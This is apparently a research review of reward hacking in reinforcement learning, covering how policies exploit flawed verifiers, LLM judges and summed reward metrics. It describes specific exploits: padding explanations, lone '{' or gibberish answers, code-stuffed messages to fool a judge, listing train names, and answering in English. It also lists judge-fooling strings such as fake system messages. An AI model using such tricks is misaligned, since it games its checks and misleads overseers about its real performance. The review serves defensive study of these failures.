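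Citing extra features is a safe way to raise the sufficiency score, even though a precise explanation scores just as well. A policy that is unsure which features matter loses reward if it leaves out a necessary one, but loses nothing by adding an irrelevant one.

### Four results of training

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model first fine-tuned on example explanations. Training lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. The final tests used 96 requests governed by rules that did not appear in training. Every run started from a true reward of 0.731. The selection errors in the table come from a second audit, which used rules like those in training.

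| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
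| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

The policy exploited the sufficiency verifier by padding its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the verifier's average score on the test requests reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features cited during training rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became shorter, so monitoring for longer explanations would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier, which also ignores irrelevant features, led to the same behaviour.

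**Saturation.** A module saturates when it gives every output in a group the same score, usually the maximum. The outcome-only verifier saturated almost immediately because nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began. Exploitation can also cause saturation. Once the policy had learned to pad, the sufficiency verifier gave full marks to every output in many groups, and between a third and a half of the training steps with that verifier gave no signal.

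Random noise diluted the signal. Every step still had one, but much of it was wrong. The final true reward was 0.821 with 5% noise and 0.641 with 30%. Citation counts did not rise as they had under the sufficiency verifier. With 30% noise, the verifier's scores averaged 0.456 near the end of training, well below the policy's final true reward.

**Harmless errors.** The verifier with outdated rules scored explanations far too low but usually still ranked better ones above worse ones, and the policies trained against it did about as well as those trained on exact scores. The language-model judge was also harmless in its single run. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit it because its scores were too high early in training, but the audit found few ranking errors. Coarse categories were slightly less safe. One of the two runs scored 0.065 lower than exact training, which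 exceeded the researchers' 0.05 limit for a harmless error.

### Damage without exploitation

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. Training on the exact verifier ended with an average true reward of 0.871. The sufficiency verifier caused damage of 0.204 and 0.232 in its two runs, and 30% noise caused damage of 0.230. The damage was about equal, but only the sufficiency verifier led the policy to learn a behaviour that the verifier overrated.

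This is evidence against the simple claim that a policy exploits the least accurate module. The outcome-only verifier had the worst selection error, but the policy didn't exploit it because it rewarded padding no more than a precise explanation. The verifier with the heaviest noise also had a higher selection error than the sufficiency verifier, but its errors were random, so no kind of explanation could reliably trigger them. A policy can exploit a module only if the module consistently rewards some bad behaviour that the policy is able to produce.

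A module can ruin training even if the policy doesn't exploit it. The recall-only verifier and 15% noise had almost the same selection error (0.193 and 0.192) and caused similar damage (0.179, against 0.193 and 0.223). A developer who looks only for suspicious behaviour would notice the padding but could miss the noise. Under heavy noise, the policy finished below its starting point of 0.731, so such noise may do more than slow learning. Random updates probably undid some of what the policy learned in fine-tuning.

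The researchers summarised the runs with a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, close to the actual 0.204. For 30% noise it gives 0.27, against an actual 0.230. It is much less accurate for the outcome-only run, giving 0.07 against an actual 0.158. The researchers fitted the slopes after these runs finished, using the second audit, so the close matches are not successful predictions.

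When one module of a composite grader saturates, the weights may no longer show which module is driving training. Suppose half the reward comes from an outcome check and half from a sufficiency check. Once every explanation states the right decision, the outcome check adds 0.5 to every reward and no longer affects the advantages. The sufficiency check alone then drives training, even though it has only half the weight. A noisy module instead weakens the signal from the other modules, because its random scores increase the spread of rewards within each group, and computing the advantages involves dividing by that spread.

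### What replicated

The researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware, two base models and several training set-ups. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency verifier caused damage and the policy cited more features than it did under the exact verifier. The damage was more than twice its standard error in seven of them. The recall-only verifier again caused padding, and it did more damage than the sufficiency verifier in the matching run (0.122 compared with 0.083). Optimistic verifiers still had the steeper slope, by a factor of 3.2 rather than the earlier 2.3, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

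The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused an average drop of 0.218 in the original runs but drops of only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Further tests varied the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but none of these explained the difference. One result suggests that a policy needs some competence before padding hurts it. The smaller base model, Phi-3.5-mini, dropped by only 0.017 after a short initial fine-tuning but by 0.087 after a longer one.

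Heavy noise again did nearly as much damage as exploitation. In two matched pairs of runs, 30% noise caused damage of 0.071 and 0.068, while the sufficiency verifier caused 0.083 and 0.093. However, 15% noise no longer resembled the recall-only verifier, because the noise now caused damage of less than 0.02. Damage from the outcome-only verifier varied widely, from 0.019 with one seed to 0.094 with the other; a policy can drift a long way while a saturated score stays near its maximum.

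### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

Studies of random errors have reached conflicting conclusions about how much noise training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short programs, and sometimes reversed the test results for every program in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without noise. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.817. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the confidence intervals allow for larger losses at the lower noise levels.

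This kind of noise is unusually mild because it keeps comparisons within a group intact or reverses all of them. If A stands for the correct advantages, a reversed group has advantages of −A. With a probability p of reversal, the average is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 30% noise, the average update is 0.4 × A, which is weaker but still points in the right direction, though limits on the size of each update complicate this in practice. Independent errors instead scramble the order within a group. The best score was 0.854 when Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results, and 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

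The noise percentages in different studies therefore don't mean the same thing. In the access-rule experiment, a 15% chance of flipping each of ten features altered about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10). The training method matters too. Under earlier settings, which did not limit the size of updates, the policy trained with that noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083. Under the same settings, one run with the exact verifier also collapsed to 0.401, so noise was not the only cause.

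Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on the same arithmetic task in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of problems before training and 85.6% after training with an exact verifier. When the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%. When it rejected half of all correct answers at random, the model reached 84.1%.

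Systematic errors had much more varied effects. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model reached only 64.3% accuracy. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The results differed because the model learned to open otherwise ordinary solutions with "Certainly", but with "python" it learned to write code and invent the code's output. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw had no effect on it.

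The researchers then ran 51 further experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the flaw. They measured how often the model used each phrase before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and went with worse ones, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to about 2%. "Let me verify" went with worse answers almost as strongly but appeared in only 5.9%, and rewarding it did almost no harm, with the model reaching 89% accuracy. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear, as the evidence on exposure would suggest, but those that went with better answers could still spread alongside correct work. "Add the first" appeared in only 5.1% of answers, yet training reinforced it and accuracy stalled at 72%.

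The initial error rate poorly predicted these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct number. In another, it accepted them on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors, yet the final accuracy was worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided version pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematically rejecting correct answers was usually less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can often avoid a form of answer that a module wrongly rejects, but wrongly accepting a form rewards the policy for continuing to use it.

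Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. For random errors, a useful measure is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is J. Theory predicts that learning slows as J falls towards zero and reverses when J is negative. This explains many of the results in which noise seemed harmless, but there are exceptions. In one study, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The evidence is also narrow, as 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the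 Qwen family.

J treats error rates as fixed while the policy changes, so it cannot identify errors that the policy will learn to trigger. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, the grader was a four-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The scores it gave rose throughout training, while the policy's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. This looks like exploitation, though the researchers did not identify a specific exploit. Their results support the claim that training tolerates random noise, but the researchers don't extend that claim to persistent blind spots.

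### Choosing which errors to repair

Two verifiers with the same error rate can differ in how often the same mistake recurs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Under GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had a different wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all 64 had the same one.

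The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rejecting an answer on one problem also makes it less likely on others. A wrong answer that is accepted on every problem is never made less likely in this way. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect. When two repairs fixed equal numbers of errors, removing the shared wrong answer left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The answers were only two digits long, so the size of the effect may be very different in a large language model.

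Finding the errors worth repairing requires some knowledge of which outputs are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone cannot provide this knowledge. A verifier that accepts only correct outputs and one that also accepts wrong ones can produce identical records, so no monitor that uses only the record can tell them apart. In the paper's test, a language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

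The researchers then checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and added a correction that made the errors they found less likely. Accuracy rose to 95.2%. The conditions favoured the correction, because the model had already learned both the correct method and the shortcut before reinforcement learning began.

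## Exact checks combined with a language-model judge

An exact check, such as a program that compares an answer with a stored solution, rarely accepts wrong work but often rejects correct work in an unexpected form. A language-model judge can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but it may also accept nonsense. Some developers combine the two in one grader, hoping that each will compensate for the other's errors. Two such graders, one for mathematics and one for software agents, used opposite rules for combining the two results, and in both cases the policy exploited the judge.

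### A judge for the answers a rule rejects

In the hybrid grader that *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested, a rule-based program examines each answer first. An answer that passes earns the reward. If it fails, a judge compares it with the stored solution and makes the final decision. One acceptance is therefore enough, and for any kind of wrong answer

hybrid's false-positive rate = rule's rate + (1 − rule's rate) × judge's rate

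where the judge's rate covers only answers that the rule has rejected. The rule does not accept a lone "{" as the solution to a mathematics problem, so the hybrid accepts that string exactly as often as the judge does. However strict the rule is, it cannot bring the hybrid's rate below the judge's. Requiring both to accept would stop the string, but then the judge could never rescue a correct answer that the rule had rejected.

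These corrections matter because rules reject many correct answers. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics collections and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming that its labels closely matched those of two people. Nearly every answer that three popular rules accepted was correct, but one rule rejected 22% of the correct answers on the hardest collection, Skywork-OR1. Hugging Face's Math-Verify, the rule used in the hybrid, rejected more than half of the correct answers on a collection of science questions.

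The table gives results for DeepScaleR, the dataset used in the main training runs. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The untrained judge is the DeepSeek model, and its fine-tuned version is R1-Distill-Verifier. Lyu and colleagues also compared these two models.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
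| Rule alone | 0.995 | 0.935 |
| Untrained judge alone | 0.979 | 0.774 |
| Rule, then untrained judge | 0.986 | 0.968 |
| Fine-tuned judge alone | 0.977 | 0.892 |
| Rule, then fine-tuned judge | 0.983 | 0.973 |

Adding either judge recovered at least half of the correct answers that the rule had missed. With the fine-tuned judge, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, and on Skywork-OR1 it rose from 1.2% to 4.1%. These increases look small, but they were measured only on sincere attempts by a capable model.

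### Where reward and accuracy parted

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, a held-out judge, GPT-4o, scored the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems.

The policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to a peak of 55.0 with the rule alone, and to 57.3 with the untrained judge added. In both runs the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged at about step 450, but GPT-4o's scores did not rise with it. Near the end of training, GPT-4o's scores fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The run's best checkpoint scored 55.6, so a developer who looked only at peak results would have seen a slight improvement over the rule alone.

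The same judge failed on two other collections. On Skywork-OR1, reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged at about step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 when trained with the rule alone. On the science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with the rule alone gave 41.4%.

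GPT-4o is an imperfect outside measure because its labels also helped select the fine-tuned judge's training data. Similar tricks can also fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o had an average false-positive rate of 14.6% on lone symbols and generic opening phrases. The damage may therefore have been somewhat greater than its scores showed.

Most of the exploits were either a single character such as "{" or a long run of random text. In one case, the policy answered "{" when the correct answer was 0.3. The judge interpreted the brace as the set {0.3}, treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number, and accepted the answer. In another, the judge wrote almost no reasoning before accepting a block of gibberish as equal to 2,039,191. The rule rejected all such answers, so these rewards came only from the judge. Nothing in the runs suggests that the policy exploited the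 rule.

### Why the policy exploited the more accurate judge

Within the hybrid, the simple claim that a policy exploits the least accurate module holds, because the policy exploited the judge, which had lower precision and recall than the rule. The claim fails when comparing judges. On the answers the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge and not the original.

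The judge's fine-tuning offers a partial explanation. The researchers took answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, had the small judge assess each one eight times, and trained it on the assessments that agreed with GPT-4o. This produced about 20,000 training examples. A strong model would hardly ever answer with a lone brace, so probably few of these examples showed the judge rejecting one.

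The researchers then tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on each judge, the same kinds that Lyu and colleagues later reused. Acceptance rates for some of them were:

| Kind of answer | Untrained judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| Claim that an AI has confirmed the answer | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Lone symbol | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
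| Average of all 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% |

These averages do not fully explain the training runs. Fine-tuning halved the acceptance of gibberish, but gibberish was one of the two main exploits. The untrained judge accepted lone symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned one, but the policy never exploited this. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the untrained judge's flaws. That is hard to reconcile with the training run against the fine-tuned judge, where a policy with the same starting point found very similar strings.

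The "lone symbol" figure combines several characters, so it may hide an important difference in how often the judges accept "{". Lyu and colleagues found that the judge accepted "{" 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 63% after. They list step-by-step rewards for only one run, in which the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.56. If the other runs were similar, the original judge accepted "{" less often than the policy's ordinary answers and the fine-tuned judge accepted it more often, so only the fine-tuned judge would have reinforced it on a typical problem. Chance could also have played a part, since there was only one run for each judge on each collection.

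The two judges also received different prompts. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the original question, while the untrained judge's contained only the two answers to compare. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out where possible, so some of the fine-tuned judge's weakness may have come from its prompt.

When the researchers trained a policy against a hybrid with the same aggregation rule but a different judge, xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores at all seven checkpoints they list, the last at step 550. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it accepted the worthless answers only 0.4% of the time on average. The researchers argue that misleading answers can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that training on plain verdicts teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant text. Model size probably doesn't explain the low acceptance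 rate, because a version of xVerify with only half a billion parameters accepted just 0.1%.

A low acceptance rate on a fixed list of strings is still weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted only 1.2% of the worthless answers in this test, but it was also the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. The empty openers it rewarded there were not among the 13 kinds of answer tested here. The prompts and questions also differed between the test and the run, but a developer who relied on the list would have judged this model safe.

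Under an "any may pass" rule, a cautious judge works better than a balanced one because the exact check already accepts most correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If it had the same error rates on the answers that Math-Verify rejects, the hybrid's recall on DeepScaleR would still rise from 0.935 to about 0.975. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted solutions, and a trained policy may find wrong answers that the judge accepts more often.

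### Gaia2, where every check must pass

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent, a language model that can operate software, carries out tasks on a simulated smartphone. The agent can use 101 tools across apps such as email, calendars and shopping. Some tools only read information, while others write, meaning they change something or send a message. The verifier ignores read actions, because there are many reasonable ways to look for information. It compares the agent's write actions with a minimal correct sequence that a person prepared.

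The comparison begins with a count. If the agent has not used each write tool the correct number of times, it fails at once. The verifier then tries to match every action in the prepared sequence to one of the agent's actions:

- Hard checks require exact agreement on details such as which email the agent replied to.
- Soft checks use a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to decide whether freer text, such as the body of an email, is equivalent to the prepared version.
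- A check of order requires each action to come after the actions it depends on.
- For tasks with a set delay, the agent must act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the correct moment.

The agent succeeds only if every prepared action finds a match, so an action that fails a hard check cannot make up for it by passing a soft one. On 450 human-labelled runs, which were again sincere attempts, this verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A language model given all the same criteria in a single prompt had a precision of only 0.53.

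*ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the software behind the benchmark, reported that the agent exploited an early version of the verifier during training. This happened on search tasks, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. The only write action these tasks need is the message giving the user the answer. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the soft check and led it to accept. In one case, the user asked which contact appeared most often in the calendar. The agent replied with a friendly opening and a long series of nested template conditions about attendees, but did not name anyone.

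The agent passed the hard checks legitimately. It had to send one message to the user, which it did, and there was no email to identify, no order to respect and no deadline. Only the soft check tested whether the answer was right. For this kind of output, the false-positive rate of the whole verifier was therefore the judge's own, as it was for a lone brace in the mathematics hybrid. The judge decided the outcome in both systems, although their aggregation rules were opposite. In the hybrid, it overrode the rule's rejection of the bad answer, while in Gaia2 the hard checks correctly accepted the message without testing its content.

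A module's share of that power can vary from task to task, even within the same grader. In a task that requires ten changes to the right contacts, a block of code in one message would not help an agent that had changed the wrong ones. The researchers reported the exploit only for search tasks, where the strict checks had the least to examine. This is consistent with the policy exploiting the most influential module, but also with it exploiting the least accurate one, because the soft judge was probably both in those tasks.

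To stop the exploit, Froger and colleagues added another soft check, which assesses the style of a message without reference to the task. A message full of code now has to pass this check as well as the content check. Judging that no sensible assistant would write such a message is much easier than judging which contact is correct. In follow-up experiments, the style check stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking, although the researchers give no figures or training lengths. It would not stop a fluent, ordinary-looking message that misled the content check.

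### When policies exploit exact checks

Neither case shows that exact checks are safe in general. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic problems graded by a checker that contains no language model. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker runs the proposed rule and accepts it if it covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it doesn't explain the labels.

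To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and ran each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. Across 1,000 problems, GPT-5 nano passed the original check but failed the new one 368 times, and GPT-5 did so four times. In some answers, the list was made to look like a rule but still named individual cars. Eight models that had apparently not been trained by reinforcement learning with exact checkers never did this, but OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so the comparison is partly guesswork.

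A training experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one against the original check and the other against the check with new names. In the first run, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated by about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale by step 500. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

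The original checker calculated correctly, since every list it accepted gave the right labels. The fault was in what it was designed to check, as with the sufficiency verifier that rewarded padded explanations. Measuring how often such a program miscalculates would give an error rate of zero and miss the problem. The repair required only a second exact test, not a language model.

Exact checks can also reward wrong work without the policy learning to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write short programs, using either the roughly three tests that come with each task or a set of about a hundred extra tests. The short test sets inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. In the main model's runs, nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs, and most of the rest reflected quirks of the tests. But untrained models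 already produced the same wrong programs, and the share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 400 steps. On new problems, the models trained on the short sets finished only 0.2 points behind those trained on the larger set.

The difference may be that listing the trains works on every train problem, while a particular bug usually gets past the tests for only one task. This fits the multiplication runs of Li and colleagues, in which only widely shared wrong answers spread. Zhang's models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

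The rule in the mathematics hybrid also has a known gap. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) gave Math-Verify 60 answers that should have failed under a strict standard, and it accepted ten. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter program rejected all of them but could read fewer answer formats. Ray did not train a language model. A policy could exploit this gap only if it could write the right value without solving the problem.

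When policies exploit exact checks, developers sometimes add a judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplemented rules that check instruction following with preference models or with language models that check whether a response meets the request's intent. These additions require extra memory and computing time during training. They can help only if the judge's disapproval lowers the reward of a response that has passed the rules. The mathematics hybrid could not have benefited in this way, because its judge never received an answer that the rule had accepted.

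## Two metrics added together: translation and readability

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. One model learned to raise its jReadability score by writing no Japanese.

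### A translation in English

The researchers trained three models of about three billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini, a held-out judge, then compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model, considering both accuracy and readability. No people rated the translations.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
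| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Plain GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT for all three models, but only Llama ended up worse than it was before training. MO-GRPO, the researchers' corrected method, had the highest win rate for each model.

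In one example, the source sentence described how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade. Llama, trained with plain GRPO, answered in English rather than Japanese that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. After MO-GRPO training, Llama wrote a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. Answering in English raised the readability score by 0.59 and lowered the BLEURT score by only 0.12. The readability formula failed more badly, but BLEURT also gave a fairly high score to an answer in the wrong language.

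The same thing happened in Chinese, where the researchers replaced jReadability with TRank, a multilingual readability metric. The share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after plain GRPO.

### Why the more variable score dominates

Ichihara and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the correlation between each reward and the advantage. A reward with a correlation near 1 largely determines which outputs training reinforces, while one with a correlation near 0 has little effect. For a plain sum of rewards under GRPO,

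correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. Because the advantage divides the total by σ, its covariance with reward i is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ, and dividing by σᵢ gives the correlation. The theorem assumes very large groups, but the same formula holds in a small group if all the quantities are computed from that group.

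If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and each reward's correlation with the sum is σᵢ/σ. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The variance of their sum is 1 + 25 = 26, so σ is about 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the sum is 1/5.10, or about 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10, or about 0.98. The policy learns almost entirely from the second reward, although the developer gave both the same weight.

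The translation scores had unequal spreads too. For Llama's Japanese outputs, the standard deviation of jReadability was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the kind of text. In Chinese, the standard deviation of TRank was more than ten times that of BLEURT on literary, social-media and spoken text. These figures describe variation across many source texts, so the ratios within a GRPO group may differ.

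When the rewards conflict, training on their sum can reduce accuracy instead of merely failing to improve it. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1, readability has one of 3, and their correlation is −0.5. The covariance is −1.5 and the variance of the total is 1 + 9 − 3 = 7. Accuracy's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 1.5)/√7, or about −0.19, so training tends to favour less accurate translations. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the two rewards is below −1/3. BLEURT and jReadability were negatively correlated during training, which may help explain why BLEURT fell.

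GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cause this bias, because it rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged. When Llama was trained with Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the division, 70.7% of its supposed Chinese translations were not in Chinese.

### Normalizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by that reward's own standard deviation before adding the results:

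advantage = sum over rewards of (reward i − group mean of reward i) / σᵢ

If two rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the advantage. If the correlation between the rewards is ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, which is never negative.

If the two example translations formed a group of two, plain GRPO would give the English answer an advantage of +1 and the Japanese answer −1. Under MO-GRPO, the English answer would get +1 for readability and −1 for accuracy, and the Japanese answer would get the reverse, so both would total zero. Separate normalization removes the incentive to write English in this pair without creating one to write Japanese.

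Sampling more translations per prompt made the problem worse under plain GRPO. As the group size increased from two to six, Sarashina's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Under MO-GRPO, both scores changed by no more than 0.01.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the same separate normalization for a different reason. They noticed that GRPO can give identical advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Suppose a policy samples two outputs and each can satisfy zero, one or two pass/fail rewards:

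| Rewards satisfied by the two outputs | GRPO advantages | Advantages after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO gives the better of two outputs the same advantage whether it satisfies one reward or both. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, which doubles the advantage when an output is better on both. It then normalizes the summed advantages across the whole training batch so that they do not grow as developers add rewards.

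GDPO still loses some information. With equal weights, it can't distinguish outputs in a group of three where each satisfies exactly one of two rewards, although Liu and colleagues suggest it can. Every output that satisfies one reward fails the other, so the two normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel.

### Influence or weakness?

The readability metric varied more than BLEURT and was also easier to game. The main experiment therefore cannot show whether Llama exploited it because it was influential or because it was weak. Two further experiments each changed only one of these properties.

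In the first, the researchers patched TRank to give a very bad score to any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. The patched metric still varied more than BLEURT, so it kept its influence. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Original metric: not in Chinese | Original metric: win rate | Patched metric: not in Chinese | Patched metric: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
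| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Either repair was enough to prevent most of the damage. Plain GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO once the flaw was patched, even though one score still dominated the total. Equalising the scores' influence left the flaw in place, but Llama rarely exploited it. In this case, exploitation required a module that was both easy to fool and influential in the total.

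The second experiment changed only the scales. The researchers estimated each score's mean and standard deviation from older translation data and kept them fixed throughout training. Readability hacking did not appear here either, so the benefit seems to come from putting the scores on comparable scales rather than from recalculating the scales for each group.

The starting policy also mattered. Before training, Llama already failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its outputs, so training had many examples to reinforce. This fits the evidence on exposure, although the paper does not give Qwen's starting rate. Among larger models translating into Japanese, plain GRPO slightly lowered BLEURT for an 8B Llama but improved readability for a 7B Qwen without lowering its BLEURT.

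Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments suggest that a module's influence can matter even when no module has an obvious flaw. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format check gave 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call tools but never produced the required format, though the format check was probably easier to satisfy. With the division, 76.3% of outputs had the right format, perhaps because a format difference then counts fully in groups where correctness is tied. GDPO raised this to 80.7%.

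Even rewards on the same scale can improve at different rates. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the policy received one reward of 0 or 1 for a correct answer and another of 0 or 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, it reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

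Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments. With GDPO, this change raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### The cost of an equal say

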